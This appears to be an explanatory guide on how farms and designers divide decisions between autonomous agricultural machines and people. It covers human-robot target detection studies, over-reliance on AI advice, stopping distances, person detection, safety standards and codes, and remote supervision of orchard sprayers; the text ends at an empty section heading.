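Oversight law mostly concerns who must be able to see and stop a machine. It leaves open who makes many of the decisions during normal work, such as which row to enter next or which fruit to cut, so somebody has to divide them between the machine and the people around it. Dividing them by job ("the robot sprays, the foreman supervises") is too coarse, because decisions within a single job differ greatly in danger and urgency.

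### Listing and assigning the decisions

A farm or a designer can make the division in four steps:

1. List every decision in one run of the task, from choosing the rows to restarting after a stop.
2. For each decision, note what an error would cost, how much time there is, and who sees the situation best.
3. Give the decision to the machine, to a person, or to the machine with a person's approval, leaving out any option that the law forbids.
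4. Name the person, and settle what the machine does if that person doesn't answer.

This is a working method rather than a validated instrument. For a self-driving vineyard sprayer that aims at individual grape clusters, the result might look like this:

| Decision | Cost of an error | Time available | Who sees best | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which rows to enter today | Spray reaches a crew | Hours | The foreman, who knows where the crews are | Person |
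| How to steer along the row | Damaged vines | Fractions of a second | The machine | Machine |
| Which clusters to spray | Wasted chemical, or disease that spreads | Seconds | Varies with light and leaves | Machine, with approval where errors are expensive |
| When the wind is too strong | Spray drifts onto people | Minutes | The machine's wind sensor | Machine, within a limit that a person sets |
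| When to stop for a possible person | Injury or death | Under a second | The machine, or anyone close by | Machine, and anyone who can reach a stop button |
| When to continue after a stop | Injury or death | Minutes | Whoever can see the whole row | Person |

The three considerations often conflict. A mistake about whether someone is in the row could kill, which favors having a person decide, but only the machine can react in under a second. The conflict can be resolved by considering separately the errors of stopping when the row is empty and moving when someone is in it. A needless stop wastes only a minute, so the machine can stop on weak evidence without asking anyone. Restarting depends on the same judgment, but a person should make it because waiting does little harm and there is time to look. European law similarly lets a supervisor restart a machine only with a view of its working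 area.

A field worker often has the best view. A remote supervisor sees only what the camera shows, while the picker who has just loaded a harvest-aid robot can see whether her colleague's hand is still under the crate. A farm could sensibly let her decide when the robot pulls away.

Sharing a single decision between a person and a machine can slow the work. *Human-robot collaboration for agricultural Robot guidance* describes off-road driving experiments that compared a person guiding a robot alone with a person and the robot sharing the guidance. When the guidance consisted of directions, sharing it made the task take longer. Steering needs constant small corrections, so the person and the robot probably interfere with each other. It may be better to split the decision in two, as the table does, with a person choosing the rows and the machine steering along them.

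### Experiments on finding fruit together

Researchers have looked most closely at the question of what counts as a target. Fruit-picking robots used to miss a lot of fruit and to mistake many leaves and shadows for fruit, and a group in Israel tested whether a person could make up for this. They compared four arrangements:

- The person finds and marks the fruit unaided.
- The robot suggests targets, and the person approves the correct ones and marks any that the robot missed.
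- The robot marks targets, and the person cancels the wrong ones and adds any that the robot missed.
- The robot marks targets alone.

The two middle arrangements look alike on a screen, but in Baum and Laux's terms, the person acts as a gate when the robot only suggests targets and as a switch when the robot marks them.

*Human-Machine Collaboration for Melons Detection* (2000), an early experiment, found that adding a person to the system cut detection time by 20% and the number of operations by 40%. In *Human-robot collaboration for improved target recognition of agricultural robots*, Bechar and Edan (2003) tested levels of collaboration in the laboratory on images taken in the field. Working together raised performance by 4% over a person alone and by 14% over the robot alone, according to the systematic review *Human–Robot Interaction in Agriculture* by Benos, Moysiadis and colleagues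 (2023).

Which of those two figures matters depends on how a farm works now. A grower whose workers already find the fruit would gain 4%, which might not pay for the robot. A grower planning to run the robot unattended has more reason to add a person. In either case, the experiment is weak evidence about real crews, because Benos and colleagues judged that its participants did not closely represent the people who would do such work, and a laboratory test is a poor measure of how attentive workers are at the end of a shift.

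Berenstein and Edan (2017) tested the idea in a vineyard in *Human-robot collaborative site-specific sprayer*. A remote operator worked with a robotic sprayer to find and spray the targets, and the system used 50% less spray material. This shows that the arrangement can work outdoors, but not how much the operator contributed, because targeted spraying saves material whether a person or the machine picks the targets.

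People may also prefer some robot errors to others. In *Toward Robot Co-Labourers for Intelligent Farming*, Huang (2020) had 30 users look for strawberries with two detection programs. The first tended to mark things that were not strawberries, and the second tended to miss fruit. Sessions averaged 52.7 correct marks, 6.7 false marks and 29.0 missed strawberries with the first program, and 36.5, 0.7 and 43.0 with the second. Sessions with either program took just under eight minutes.

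Users were more tolerant of the program that made false marks, possibly because a false mark is easy to see, while finding a missed strawberry means searching the whole picture again. But that program also found more of the fruit, about 65% compared with 46%, so users may have preferred it because it was better. Neither program was more accurate than a person working alone, although users felt the robots would speed up the job.

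### Putting a price on each error

Bechar, Meyer and Edan (2009), in *An Objective Function to Evaluate Performance of Human-Robot Collaboration*, developed a way to calculate which of the four arrangements is best. A detector can produce four results: a hit (a real target, marked), a miss (a real target, unmarked), a false alarm (something else, marked) and a correct rejection (something else, unmarked). Each has a value, which is usually negative for misses and false alarms. In simplified form, the value of an arrangement is:

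**(hits × value of a hit) + (misses × value of a miss) + (false alarms × value of a false alarm) + (correct rejections × value of a correct rejection) − cost of time**

Suppose, with illustrative figures, that a harvesting robot meets 1,000 objects in a melon field, 400 of them ripe melons. Correctly identifying a ripe melon (a hit) is worth €1, missing one costs €0.50 because someone must come back for it, and correctly rejecting any other object is worth nothing. Time costs €1 a minute. At first, a false alarm costs €0.10 because the gripper closes on a leaf. Later in the season, the robot starts to mistake unripe melons for ripe ones, and each one it cuts costs €1.

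| Who decides | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct rejections | Minutes | Value if a false alarm costs €0.10 | Value if it costs €1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot alone | 360 | 40 | 90 | 510 | 20 | €311 | €230 |
| Robot suggests, person approves | 380 | 20 | 12 | 588 | 70 | €299 | €288 |
| Person alone | 372 | 28 | 18 | 582 | 100 | €256 | €240 |

At the lower price of ten cents per false alarm, the robot alone gains €360 from the hits and loses €20 for the misses, €9 for the false alarms and €20 for the time, which leaves €311. The robot makes 78 more false alarms without a person than with one. At ten cents each, these cost less than 50 extra minutes of checking. At €1 each they cost more, and approval becomes the best arrangement by a wide margin. The switch comes at about 26 cents, with no change in how well the robot or the person does the job.

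The time term matters just as much. At the higher price, if checking takes more than 48 minutes longer than planned, approval is no longer the best choice and the person might as well work alone. In simulations in the review by Benos and colleagues, human decision time also strongly affected performance, and the best arrangement depended on how well the person and the robot each told targets from everything else.

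Since all of these vary during a day, researchers also tried changing the arrangement as the work goes on. *Algorithms for dynamic switching of collaborative human-robot system in target recognition tasks* describes software that does this in real time, and performance improved by more than 90% in one simulation in the review. Real operators would also have to know, at every moment, whether the robot was waiting for their approval or already acting, a difficulty that a simulation can leave out.

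This kind of calculation suits decisions about crops but is a poor way to decide about people, because once an injury has a price, a large enough gain in melons will outweigh it. Nor can you tell from a total who bears each loss. Spraying a leaf because of a false alarm costs the grower a few cents, but the same false alarm next to a worker harms the worker in a way that the grower's accounts may not include. A farm should therefore assign the safety decisions first and use the calculation only for the remaining decisions.

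### How far the research supports a particular division

Benos and colleagues searched the literature up to December 2022 and found 32 studies of people and robots working together in agriculture. They sorted them into five modes of interaction:

- **Isolation:** a barrier separates people from the robot.
- **Coexistence:** there is no barrier, but no interaction either.
- **Synchronisation:** they do different tasks in different areas, in a coordinated way.
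- **Cooperation:** they do different tasks in the same area.
- **Collaboration:** they do the same task in the same area, which may be a shared screen.

Cooperation and collaboration were the most common modes of human-robot work. The modes describe how closely people and robots work together, so they don't specify who makes the decisions. A picker and a crate-carrying robot are cooperating whether the picker sends the robot off or it leaves on a timer. People around the same machine can be in different modes, as when an operator who approves a sprayer's targets collaborates with it while someone pruning two rows away coexists with it.

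The review used a ten-point scale for levels of automation, from 1, where the person does everything, to 10, where the machine acts alone and ignores the person. The studies of target detection covered most of that range. The review listed no level for 14 of the 32 papers, including several on harvest-aid robots.

The field evidence is thin. Only 11 of the 32 studies included a field experiment, and 13 used only simulation. Eight studies compared the four target-finding arrangements, and only one of these, the vineyard sprayer study, was a field experiment. The review rated all 32 studies as high in methodological quality, but it scored simulations without the questions about participants that did not apply to them, so a high rating for a study without people is not evidence about how people behave.

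The review also concludes, too strongly, that people and robots together gave the best results "on all occasions". Shared steering took longer in the guidance experiments, and the strawberry programs were no more accurate than a person alone. In the simulations, the best arrangement varied with the task and the surroundings. A farm therefore has good reason to test a shared arrangement on its own crop rather than assume it will be better.

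### Advice from AI on the farm

Many AI tools only make recommendations, such as when to spray or irrigate, and a person decides. Much recent farm research examines whether people would take such advice at all. Massfeller, Hermann and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithm Aversion in Farmers' Intention to Use Decision Support Tools*, surveyed a representative sample of 250 German arable farmers in autumn 2024. Each farmer saw three pairs of offers for advice on spraying wheat against fungus, with one offer in each pair from a human adviser and the other from an AI tool. Apart from their source, the offers differed only in how often past advice had improved the farm's results, which was 85%, 90% or 95% of the time.

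Farmers who were more anxious about AI offered less for the tool relative to the adviser, even when the two performed equally well (estimated effect −0.35, 90% credible interval −0.40 to −0.31). Separate questions about intention to use such tools gave an estimated effect of −0.56, but its interval reached zero. These results are preliminary, and the purchases were hypothetical.

The University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Can AI Improve Farm Decision-Making?* describes similar reluctance among producers, many of whom prefer human experts even when automated tools give accurate recommendations. Some caution seems justified, as the Nebraska Farm Bureau reports on research in which AI could support production decisions effectively but used irrigation water less efficiently than average.

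Reluctance to adopt a tool does little to prevent overreliance on it later. These studies measure whether people want the advice, and someone who is sceptical at first may still stop checking it after a good season. The people studied are owners and managers, who can reject the advice. A hired driver who gets an instruction on his phone to start spraying may follow it without believing it is right, because refusing is riskier for him than obeying.

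*Pezego-HITL* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in Ghana in which government extension officers, who advise farmers, check AI-written pest recommendations before farmers receive them. This division is sensible by the standards above because a wrong pesticide or dose is expensive, there is usually time to check, and a local officer knows the area. To save time, the system stores approved answers and reuses them immediately when the crop, pest and growth stage match and the case is similar enough. It reused answers in 59.6% of 1,240 simulated test cases. The system can therefore apply an officer's approval, including a mistaken one, to farms the officer never considered.

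### When a person approves everything

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes earlier research on two kinds of error that over-reliance leads to. In an error of commission, a person follows bad advice, for example by approving spray on a healthy plant because the machine marked it. In an error of omission, the person overlooks a diseased plant because the machine did not mark it.

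A supervisor easily gets into the habit of checking less carefully when the machine is usually right, because each check takes effort and turns up nothing. Usually nothing goes wrong when she does, so the shortcut looks reasonable. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that over-reliance is typically unintentional, and that people rely on a system not only because they trust it but also to save time and reduce their workload. A supervisor with several machines waiting wants to save time and reduce her workload even if she trusts the machines very little.

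The experimental evidence comes largely from outside farming. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites studies from aviation, task monitoring and medical diagnosis, and adds that the size of the effect varies with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026) describes experiments in which people with a very reliable but imperfect aid did worse than people with no aid. It also cites reviews in which people were 26% more likely to decide wrongly when following erroneous advice. These figures are second-hand and come from other kinds of work, so they give reason to expect the problem on farms but not a way to estimate its size.

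In the melon example, if the person habitually approves every suggestion and adds nothing, the results are the robot's own: 360 hits and 90 false alarms. With false alarms at €1 each and the farm still paying for the full 70 minutes of checking, the total falls to €180, which is worse than any arrangement in the table. Approving suggestions faster raises the total towards €230, the value of the robot alone.

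An override rate, the share of the machine's suggestions that a person changes or rejects, can reveal this habit, but it is easy to misread. A rate near zero may mean that the person has stopped checking, or that the machine is very good. Even a rate that looks healthy does not show whether the person rejected the right suggestions. Suppose that two supervisors each answer 200 "Resume?" prompts, and in 10 cases the row is not clear. If one refuses exactly those 10 restarts, and the other refuses 10 safe restarts and approves all the dangerous ones, both have an override rate of 5%.

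To measure how well a supervisor catches a machine's errors, a farm needs some cases for which it knows the right answer. It can then count how many wrong suggestions the supervisor accepted and how many right ones they rejected. If the machine is wrong in 5% of cases and the supervisor overrides it in 0.5%, the supervisor is catching at most a tenth of the errors.

The Ghanaian project shows how a reasonable measure can improve for the wrong reason. Li and colleagues record how often officers edit a draft and how much of it they change, and aim to minimise both. Fewer edits save the officers' time if the drafts have improved. But the numbers would also fall if the officers grew tired of reading, and the system would then appear to be getting better.

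*Trusting the Tool* summarises research which found that people check more carefully if they decide before they see the machine's answer. On a farm, a supervisor could record what is in the row before the screen shows what the machine detected. For target finding, the screen could show some images without the machine's marks. This should help most with targets the machine missed, because the person has to search the whole picture instead of just judging the marks. Checking this way takes longer, so a farm might reserve it for expensive decisions and a random sample of the rest.

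Explanations are less dependable because they can increase over-reliance. They reduce it when checking the machine's answer is easy compared with doing the task unaided. A close-up photograph with the suspected disease outlined is easy to check, since an experienced grower can judge it at a glance. A message that the machine is "93% confident" gives her nothing to check. Knowing where the machine tends to fail helps more. For example, a supervisor who knows that the detector struggles with wet leaves can slow down after rain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists accurate expectations of a system's performance among the possible remedies.

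Asking for fewer approvals may also help. If the machine marks 500 clusters an hour and nearly all are obvious, requiring a tap for each one can teach the supervisor to tap without looking. The machine could spray the obvious clusters by itself and send her only the doubtful ones, with enough time to look at them. She would still need to check a few of the obvious ones now and then, because the machine can be wrong even when it rates its confidence as high.

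## Keeping people clear of the machine and making it stop

Leaving the decision to stop with the machine works only if the machine detects people in time and has room to brake. Neither is certain in a field, so makers and farms put several protections one behind another, each meant to catch what the one before it let through:

1. An operating zone with controlled entry keeps people and the machine apart.
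2. Sensors detect anyone who is in the zone anyway.
3. The machine slows down when someone is near, or when leaves or dust shorten the sensors' view.
4. If the person is in its way, it makes a protective stop.
5. If it touches someone all the same, a contact bumper cuts the drive and applies the brakes.
6. People nearby can press an emergency stop at any point.
7. After a stop, the machine stays put until a person has looked and authorised a restart.

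Each layer further down this list comes into play when the person is already closer to injury. An orchard that can keep everyone out while the sprayer runs may never need the bumper, but a strawberry grower whose robot has to come right up to the pickers can't use the top layer and depends on the rest.

### The zone and its entrances

The boundary of an operating zone is usually a line on a digital map, and the machine uses satellite positioning to stay inside it. The line isn't visible in the field, so a picker can cross it without noticing. The boundary protects people outside the zone from a straying machine, but it doesn't protect anyone inside.

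ISO 18497, the international standard for automated farm machinery, addresses only the machine's part in keeping people clear. Part 3 of ISO's *Agricultural machinery and tractors* (2024) covers systems that prevent a machine from leaving its zone unintentionally, but not the zone itself. The examples of exclusions in ISO's 2022 draft of part 3 were where the zone lies, whether its boundary is physical or virtual, and the risks of its layout. A tractor could therefore meet part 3 even if the farm had drawn the boundary across a footpath.

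The farm has to mark the boundary of the machine's work area and control who enters. A tractor at 12 km/h needs more than four metres to stop, so the boundary should be at least that far from any path where people walk, with extra for positioning error and for a boom that sticks out to the side. Controlling entry can be as simple as one open gate, a board where everyone who goes in hangs a tag, and a rule that the machine stays off while a tag is on the board. Someone who comes in through a gap in the hedge won't have hung a tag, so somebody still has to check the rows before the machine starts. In a young grain crop, this takes minutes from a pickup. It takes much longer in a mature vineyard, where the vines can hide a person three rows away, and a farmer in a hurry will be tempted to skip it.

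Grain Producers Australia's *Code of Practice Agricultural Mobile Field Machinery with Autonomous Functions in Australia* (2021) recommends separating these machines from crewed work where possible, and suggests giving people who have no part in the job another way round. Such a route costs little but is easy to forget, and without one, people will walk through the work zone to reach toilets or drinking water on the far side.

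### How far the machine travels before it stops

A machine keeps moving at full speed until its brakes act, and then needs some distance to slow down:

**stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² / (2 × deceleration)**

The delay is the time between a person coming into view and the brakes starting to slow the machine. The deceleration is how quickly the machine then loses speed. The figures below use an illustrative deceleration of 2 m/s².

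| Speed | Who triggers the stop | Delay | Travel during the delay | Travel while braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mph (0.9 m/s) | Onboard sensors | 0.5 s | 0.45 m | 0.2 m | 0.65 m |
| 2 mph (0.9 m/s) | Remote supervisor | 5 s | 4.5 m | 0.2 m | 4.7 m |
| 12 km/h (3.3 m/s) | Onboard sensors | 0.5 s | 1.7 m | 2.8 m | 4.4 m |
| 12 km/h (3.3 m/s) | Remote supervisor | 5 s | 16.7 m | 2.8 m | 19.4 m |

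A remote supervisor can take five seconds to stop a machine without being slow. They have to notice the alert, find the right screen, make sense of the picture and press stop, and then the command has to reach the machine.

Suppose a picker stands up between two beds, six metres in front of a tractor moving at 12 km/h. Onboard sensors stop the tractor with 1.5 metres to spare. If a remote supervisor has to stop it, the tractor reaches the picker after 1.8 seconds, more than three seconds before the brakes act. Better training would not prevent the collision, because even with a total delay of one second, the tractor would need 6.1 metres to stop. Remote supervision therefore cannot replace onboard detection, but it is useful for dangers that develop slowly, such as a crew heading for a row that the tractor will reach in ten minutes.

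These figures are optimistic. On wet clay, or downhill with a full tank, deceleration might be only 1 m/s², so the onboard stop from 12 km/h would take 7.2 metres. In the 2.2 seconds the tractor takes to stop on good ground, someone walking towards it covers another three metres. Under Monarch's proposal to California, the tractor would have stopped before anyone came within seven feet. Doing that at 12 km/h would require its sensors to detect an approaching person nearly ten metres away.

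### Slowing down where the view is short

The same formula gives the highest speed at which a machine can stop within a given sight distance. If the canopy hides a kneeling picker until she is two metres from the sensor, a machine with a half-second delay can go no faster than 2 m/s, or 7.2 km/h. If she only becomes visible at one metre, the limit drops to about 4.4 km/h. In both cases the machine stops just as it reaches her, so a sensible limit is lower, and it has to come down further as the crop grows.

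Machines can also slow down in steps as a person gets closer. A common arrangement has an outer warning zone, where the machine slows and signals, and an inner hazard zone, where it stops. Part 2 of the ISO series, on obstacle protection, includes an annex of design recommendations for both zones. Slowing early shrinks the inner zone, because a machine needs 4.4 metres to stop from 12 km/h but only 0.65 metres from 3.2 km/h. A harvest-aid robot can then pull up beside a picker to collect her crates without making an emergency stop while it is still across the bed from her.

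### Detecting a person among plants

These distances all assume that the sensors respond to the person as soon as she comes into view, but each kind of sensor may fail to do so in some conditions. Cameras need light and a clean lens. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, picks up reflections from dust as well as from people. Radar works through dust but gives a coarse picture, and a thermal camera loses contrast on a hot afternoon when the soil is as warm as skin. A crouching person is harder to detect because she is small, oddly shaped and half covered in leaves.

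There is little public evidence on how often farm machines fail to detect people. California's advisory committee found almost no hard data on injuries involving autonomous tractors, in the state or abroad, largely because accident reporting systems don't distinguish autonomous tractors from ordinary ones, according to Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA's plan for driverless tractors meets stiff pushback*. A lack of recorded injuries is therefore weak evidence that the machines are safe.

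John Shutske, an agricultural safety specialist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, pointed the committee to one field trial, in which Carnegie Mellon University researchers studied close calls and safety successes with automated tractors in a Florida orange grove. According to Agri-Pulse, the trial confirmed that the tractors accurately tracked their path, detected obstacles and monitored themselves. This second-hand summary gives no missed-detection rate, either overall or for people who were crouching, hidden by leaves or standing in dust. Orange trees also stand well apart on open ground, so even detailed results would be a weak guide to how well a tractor detects a picker under a strawberry canopy.

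Shutske noted that a maker's safety record may show thousands of hours without an incident but not how the machine avoided one. He wanted to know what its sensors had detected during those hours and how it had responded. If a tractor has never met a person in its path, its perfect record doesn't show how it would respond to one.

The word "obstacle" can hide the same problem. In part 1 of the standard, ISO defines an obstacle as anything that could cause or suffer harm in a collision, such as trees, rocks, people and animals. A detection rate for obstacles could be 99% because the test used mostly tree trunks. Buyers should ask for the detection rate for people, broken down by posture and by how much of the body was visible.

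They should also ask whether the rate is per image or per encounter. Suppose a detector takes ten images a second and finds a person in 95% of them. If the misses were random, the chance of missing her five times running, for half a second, would be about three in ten million. But leaves that cover her in one image usually cover her in the next, so the detector may miss her in every image until the machine is very close, even if its average over everyone in the test is 95%. To judge whether the machine would have stopped in time, they need a per-encounter figure and the distance at which it first detected each person.

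Igino Cafiero, who directs work on autonomy and high-value crops at John Deere, told the committee that simulation could supplement field trials. A simulation can put a virtual picker in thousands of positions, including ones too dangerous to try with a real person. But it may leave out conditions such as mud on a lens, so it cannot replace testing with a dummy in a real row. At the same meeting, Yancy Yap, a senior safety engineer at Cal/OSHA, raised the difficulty of combining sensors from several companies. Even if each sensor has passed its own tests, a regulator would still have to consider how they work together.

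### Bumpers and stop buttons

A contact bumper is a soft edge or bar that stops the machine when something presses on it. It doesn't need a camera view, light or software that recognises people, so it can work when the camera has failed completely. But it protects a person only if the machine can stop within the depth of the padding. Braking takes about 20 centimetres at 2 mph (3.2 km/h), which a thick bumper can absorb, but 2.8 metres at 12 km/h, which is deeper than any bumper. A bumper on a fast machine cannot prevent the blow, though it may limit how far the machine drags someone.

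An emergency stop button is useful only to people who can reach it. A picker loading crates can reach a button on the machine's side, but a picker kneeling in front of the machine would have to lean across its path. A colleague ten metres behind a tractor moving at 12 km/h would have to run faster than that to catch up, which is difficult in rubber boots between raised beds. Low buttons on every side, or a cord around the machine at knee height, help people next to it. People farther away need a stop button they can wear on a belt or around the neck. Designers cannot ensure that pickers feel free to use it.

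A stop command must also stop any attached tools. ISO counts steering, braking, the hitch, the hydraulics and the power take-off (the shaft that drives an attached tool) as separate functions of a machine. A tractor may halt on command while the mower behind it is still spinning. A farm should test the emergency stop with the tool running and time how long each part takes to stop.

### Starting again

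The most dangerous moment may come after a successful stop. A robot might stop for a picker, who then bends down to free a crate caught under its frame. She is now below the sensor's view, so if the robot restarts when the path appears clear, it will drive into her.

For this reason, a person should authorise the restart, and only after looking at the ground around the machine. Factories often put the reset button where the person pressing it can see the whole danger area and nobody inside that area can reach it. In a field, the person can walk around the machine or use cameras that show the wheels and underside as well as the path ahead. Releasing an emergency stop button should allow a restart but not trigger one. A horn and a few seconds' delay before the wheels turn give anyone the person did not see a chance to shout or move. ISO has separate clauses on start-up and on visual and audible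 signals, so a buyer can ask the maker how the machine meets each.

A full check after every stop takes time. If a robot stops because a picker crossed the bed in front of it, and she is clearly on the other side, she or a colleague can restart it immediately. The check matters most when nobody knows why the machine stopped.

### What makers and farms each have to do

Parts 1 and 2 of ISO 18497 list matters that makers should design for but leave much of the detail to others. ISO describes part 1 as a set of general principles from which committees can write standards for particular kinds of machine. Its terms are also general, with "autonomous" and "semi-autonomous" describing functions and the modes in which they run. ISO deliberately avoided carmakers' six levels of automation because no single level could describe a machine that steers itself while an operator controls the implement.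 Under part 1, makers should also tell users about residual risks, the dangers that remain after all the design measures. For example, a farm needs to know if a machine is poor at detecting kneeling people.

Part 2 of ISO 18497 covers detection, operational limits, monitoring, and faults and failures. It does not require every machine to have sensors that detect people. In the final draft, the design principles apply when a maker uses an obstacle protective system to reduce a significant hazard, and the maker's own risk assessment determines which hazards are significant. The annex on detection performance is informative, meaning that it is guidance. A buyer can therefore take compliance with the standard to mean that the maker has followed a recognised design process (part 4 covers verification), but cannot learn from it how often the machine fails to detect someone.

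Each part also has a table that matches its clauses to the requirements of the older European machinery directive, which the Machinery Regulation replaces in January 2027. In the tables for parts 1 and 2, ISO marks the directive's headings on stopping and on the travelling function, which contain its rules on emergency stops and braking, as "not covered". A maker therefore needs another way to show that its emergency stop and brakes are good enough.

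The standard is voluntary and addresses makers. The Australian code is also voluntary, but it divides the work among makers, importers, distributors, and the owners and operators of the machine. The word "must" in it marks an existing legal duty and "should" marks advice. Grain Producers Australia, which wrote it with a machinery trade body and a precision farming society, recommends that owners:

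- assess the risks of their own site before the machine arrives, with the distributor taking part
- write safe work procedures and keep them up to date when something changes
- give everyone on site general awareness training, including people who will never touch the machine
- check that the radios, Wi-Fi and positioning equipment they supply are compatible and secure
- record and investigate incidents together with the maker or distributor

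Makers should disclose the residual risks and the conditions in which the machine may work, and monitor how it performs in the field. This protects a kneeling picker better than the ISO series does, because a distributor who joins the site assessment can warn the farm about the detector's weaknesses before anyone gets hurt.

Rohan Rainbow, who led the work on the code, called it "a surrogate for regulation that is industry developed", according to Harper Adams University's *Code of Practice for autonomous crop equipment planned*. The code's acknowledgements name the three industry bodies that developed it, five machinery and spraying-equipment companies that gave input, and a state safety department that supported the work, but no union or farm workers' organisation. The code also comes from the grain industry, where a tractor may work all day without passing anyone on foot. Still, a court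 may treat a code of this kind as evidence of what was reasonably practicable, so a farm that ignores it risks legal trouble as well as injuries.

The code has not settled who is responsible for what. Australian growers surveyed in 2024, three years after the code's release, still named uncertainty about safety responsibilities as one of the obstacles to automation (Trade Farm Machinery, 2025).

Britain has had its own code, BS 8646, since 2023, and it is also voluntary. BSI's *Use of autonomous mobile machinery in agriculture and horticulture. Code of practice* (2023) covers the use of the machines as well as the equipment itself, so it too applies on the farm. It explicitly covers horticulture, so it is the more natural starting point for a fruit or vegetable grower with a crew on foot. British engineers, researchers and safety officials had met online in December 2020 to discuss whether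 they could adapt the draft Australian code.

California's staff reviewed international guidelines and standards and found no binding safety rules specific to self-propelled autonomous farm equipment. The EU's Machinery Regulation will be binding, but it covers all kinds of autonomous machines.

### Cal/OSHA's proposed starting class

Cal/OSHA proposed collecting the missing data by starting with machines that could do little harm. In fields with workers, it would allow driverless machines only if they weigh under 500 pounds, have no more than 20 horsepower, go no faster than 2 mph, and carry cameras and independent bumpers. The agency called this the "best way to collect data" on how anti-collision technology works around people, according to Cal-OSHA Reporter's *Flash Report*. In 2025, staff also included a class of light, slow machines among the options they gave the board.

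The physics supports the choice, since a 500-pound machine at 2 mph carries about 90 joules of energy, roughly as much as a 10-kilogram crate dropped from waist height. A one-tonne sprayer at 12 km/h carries about 60 times more. The slow machine can also stop within the depth of its bumper, so a worker the cameras miss may only be bruised. The horsepower limit probably matters least for collisions, because a light machine loses traction long before it can push with 20 horsepower. The limit does restrict which blades and other tools the machine can drive.

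Cal-OSHA Reporter calls the conditions "likely to be impossible to meet". It found that a home ride-on lawn mower weighs 300 to 700 pounds and has 13 to 24 horsepower, so some garden mowers would be too big for the class. Commercial mowers go four to six times faster. The class excludes every full-sized tractor, and the driverless sprayer near Faenza weighs more than four times the limit. A small robot that carries crates might fit, but most of the work farms want to automate would not.

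That objection is right about the scope of the class, but Cal/OSHA presented it as a way to learn, and a narrow start can be useful for that. The lessons may not carry over to larger machines, though. A robot at 2 mph only has to detect a picker when she is less than a metre away and fills much of the camera's view, while a tractor at 12 km/h has to detect her from five to ten metres, when she is a small shape among leaves. A year without injuries on light robots would therefore be weak evidence that tractors are safe. The data would be much more useful if every robot recorded the distance at which it first detected each person. If a robot first detected someone at three metres, she would be safe, but the record would show that a tractor at 12 km/h would have hit her.

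Others would judge machines by performance instead of weight. Agri-Pulse reports that Shutske and other safety experts asked California for design standards, recorders for near misses, mapped boundaries, rules for notifying workers, and a final performance review of any model that will work near people. Bryan Little of the California Farm Bureau wanted a simpler test, under which machines that meet international safety standards could work in fields as similar ones already do in parks and on roadsides. His comparison shows a real inconsistency in the state's rules. But the international standard for farm machines doesn't specify performance figures, so meeting it would not alone show that a machine stops for a kneeling picker. The experts' performance review would fill that gap, though somebody would have to pay for it and carry it out.

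### How the layers fail in practice

A single needless stop does little harm, but if there are thirty in a day and each takes three minutes to clear, the crew loses an hour and a half. If a person is in the way only once that day, 30 of the 31 stops are false, and everyone learns to assume that a stop means a weed or a flapping piece of plastic. Someone then turns down the sensitivity or tapes over the sensor. Factories have long had this problem with machine guards that slow production, and there is no reason to expect farm crews to be more patient at the peak of the harvest, especially when they are paid by the crate.

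Finding out what causes false stops is usually better than forbidding people to touch the sensors. The cause may be a dirty lens that needs cleaning or a branch that hangs into the row and needs cutting. Driving more slowly also reduces false stops, because the machine then needs a shorter hazard zone, and fewer leaves and posts fall inside it. The design should also make tampering pointless. A machine can check its own sensors and stay still when one stops working. If somebody has to override a faulty sensor to get the machine out of a row, it can limit its speed to a crawl and record the override.

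Radio link failures are harder to notice. A supervisor who presses stop when the signal has gone may see the button light up on the screen while the machine drives on. The usual remedy is for the control station to send a signal several times a second, and for the machine to stop by itself if no signal arrives within a set time. With a limit of two seconds, a tractor at 12 km/h travels about 9 metres after the link drops, and with ten seconds it travels about 36. A short limit is safer, but it causes more needless stops on a farm with patchy coverage, and somebody will want to lengthen it. Growers in the Australian survey also named limited connectivity as an obstacle, so pressure to lengthen the limit will be common. A portable emergency stop also depends on a radio link, so the machine needs to stop by itself if the device loses its signal or its battery goes flat.

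Safety layers can also fail together. If a detector and a supervisor each miss one person in a hundred, and they fail for unrelated reasons, both will miss only one person in ten thousand. But a supervisor often watches through the same camera that feeds the detector, so dust on its lens hides the picker from both. A second camera beside the first adds little in a dust cloud. A bumper and a stop button wired directly to the brakes still work there, provided the machine is moving slowly enough to stop in time.

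## Setting up remote supervision of several machines

A remote supervisor can rarely react fast enough to save someone in front of a moving machine. Over a shift, the supervisor sets up the job, watches several machines, responds to their alerts and decides when each may restart. A farm deciding how many machines to give one person needs to know how often alerts come and how long each takes to handle.

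### A shift with eight orchard sprayers

Unmanned Systems Technology's *Global Unmanned Spray System* describes how one person supervises up to eight GUSS sprayers, largely in the words of the company's Gary Thompson. The article is from 2020, so some details may have changed.

Much of the work happens before a sprayer moves. The supervisor marks the corners of the orchard on a satellite image and enters the row spacing, and the software draws a grid of driving rows. The supervisor then adds caution points at obstacles and no-drive zones around things like irrigation pumps. Satellite images are never perfectly accurate, so the supervisor drives out to check the map. Each day somebody checks the fuel and oil, wipes the lidar, and sets each sprayer's speed, pump pressure and route.

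If a running sprayer has a problem, its icon on the supervisor's laptop flashes red or yellow and a warning sounds, according to Unmanned Systems Technology. When pump pressure drops, for example, the icon turns red, and the supervisor can stop the sprayer at once or let it finish the row.

The supervisor has to drive out to the sprayer for some obstacles. If a power pole stands in the middle of a row, the sprayer stops 15 feet short of it and waits. The supervisor drives over, switches the sprayer to manual, steers it around the pole by remote control and presses Resume. Thompson told Unmanned Systems Technology that this takes about a minute if the supervisor is already there, but might take five from the other side of the field. The caution points show in advance where a sprayer will get stuck, so the supervisor can be there when it stops.

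Supervisors wear a vest that makes a sprayer pause when it comes within 30 feet of them, according to Hampton in *California to Revisit Ban on Driverless Tractors*. The vest protects a supervisor during a repair, but not a picker who has wandered into the orchard without one.

The sprayers also stop for a refill after a set number of rows. A truck fills the tank in about two and a half minutes, and somebody presses Resume. One truck driver can serve up to four sprayers, so a fleet of eight needs two drivers as well as the supervisor. That is fewer than three sprayers per person, and a grower comparing GUSS with ordinary tractors should count all three people.

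### Who hears about a stopped tractor

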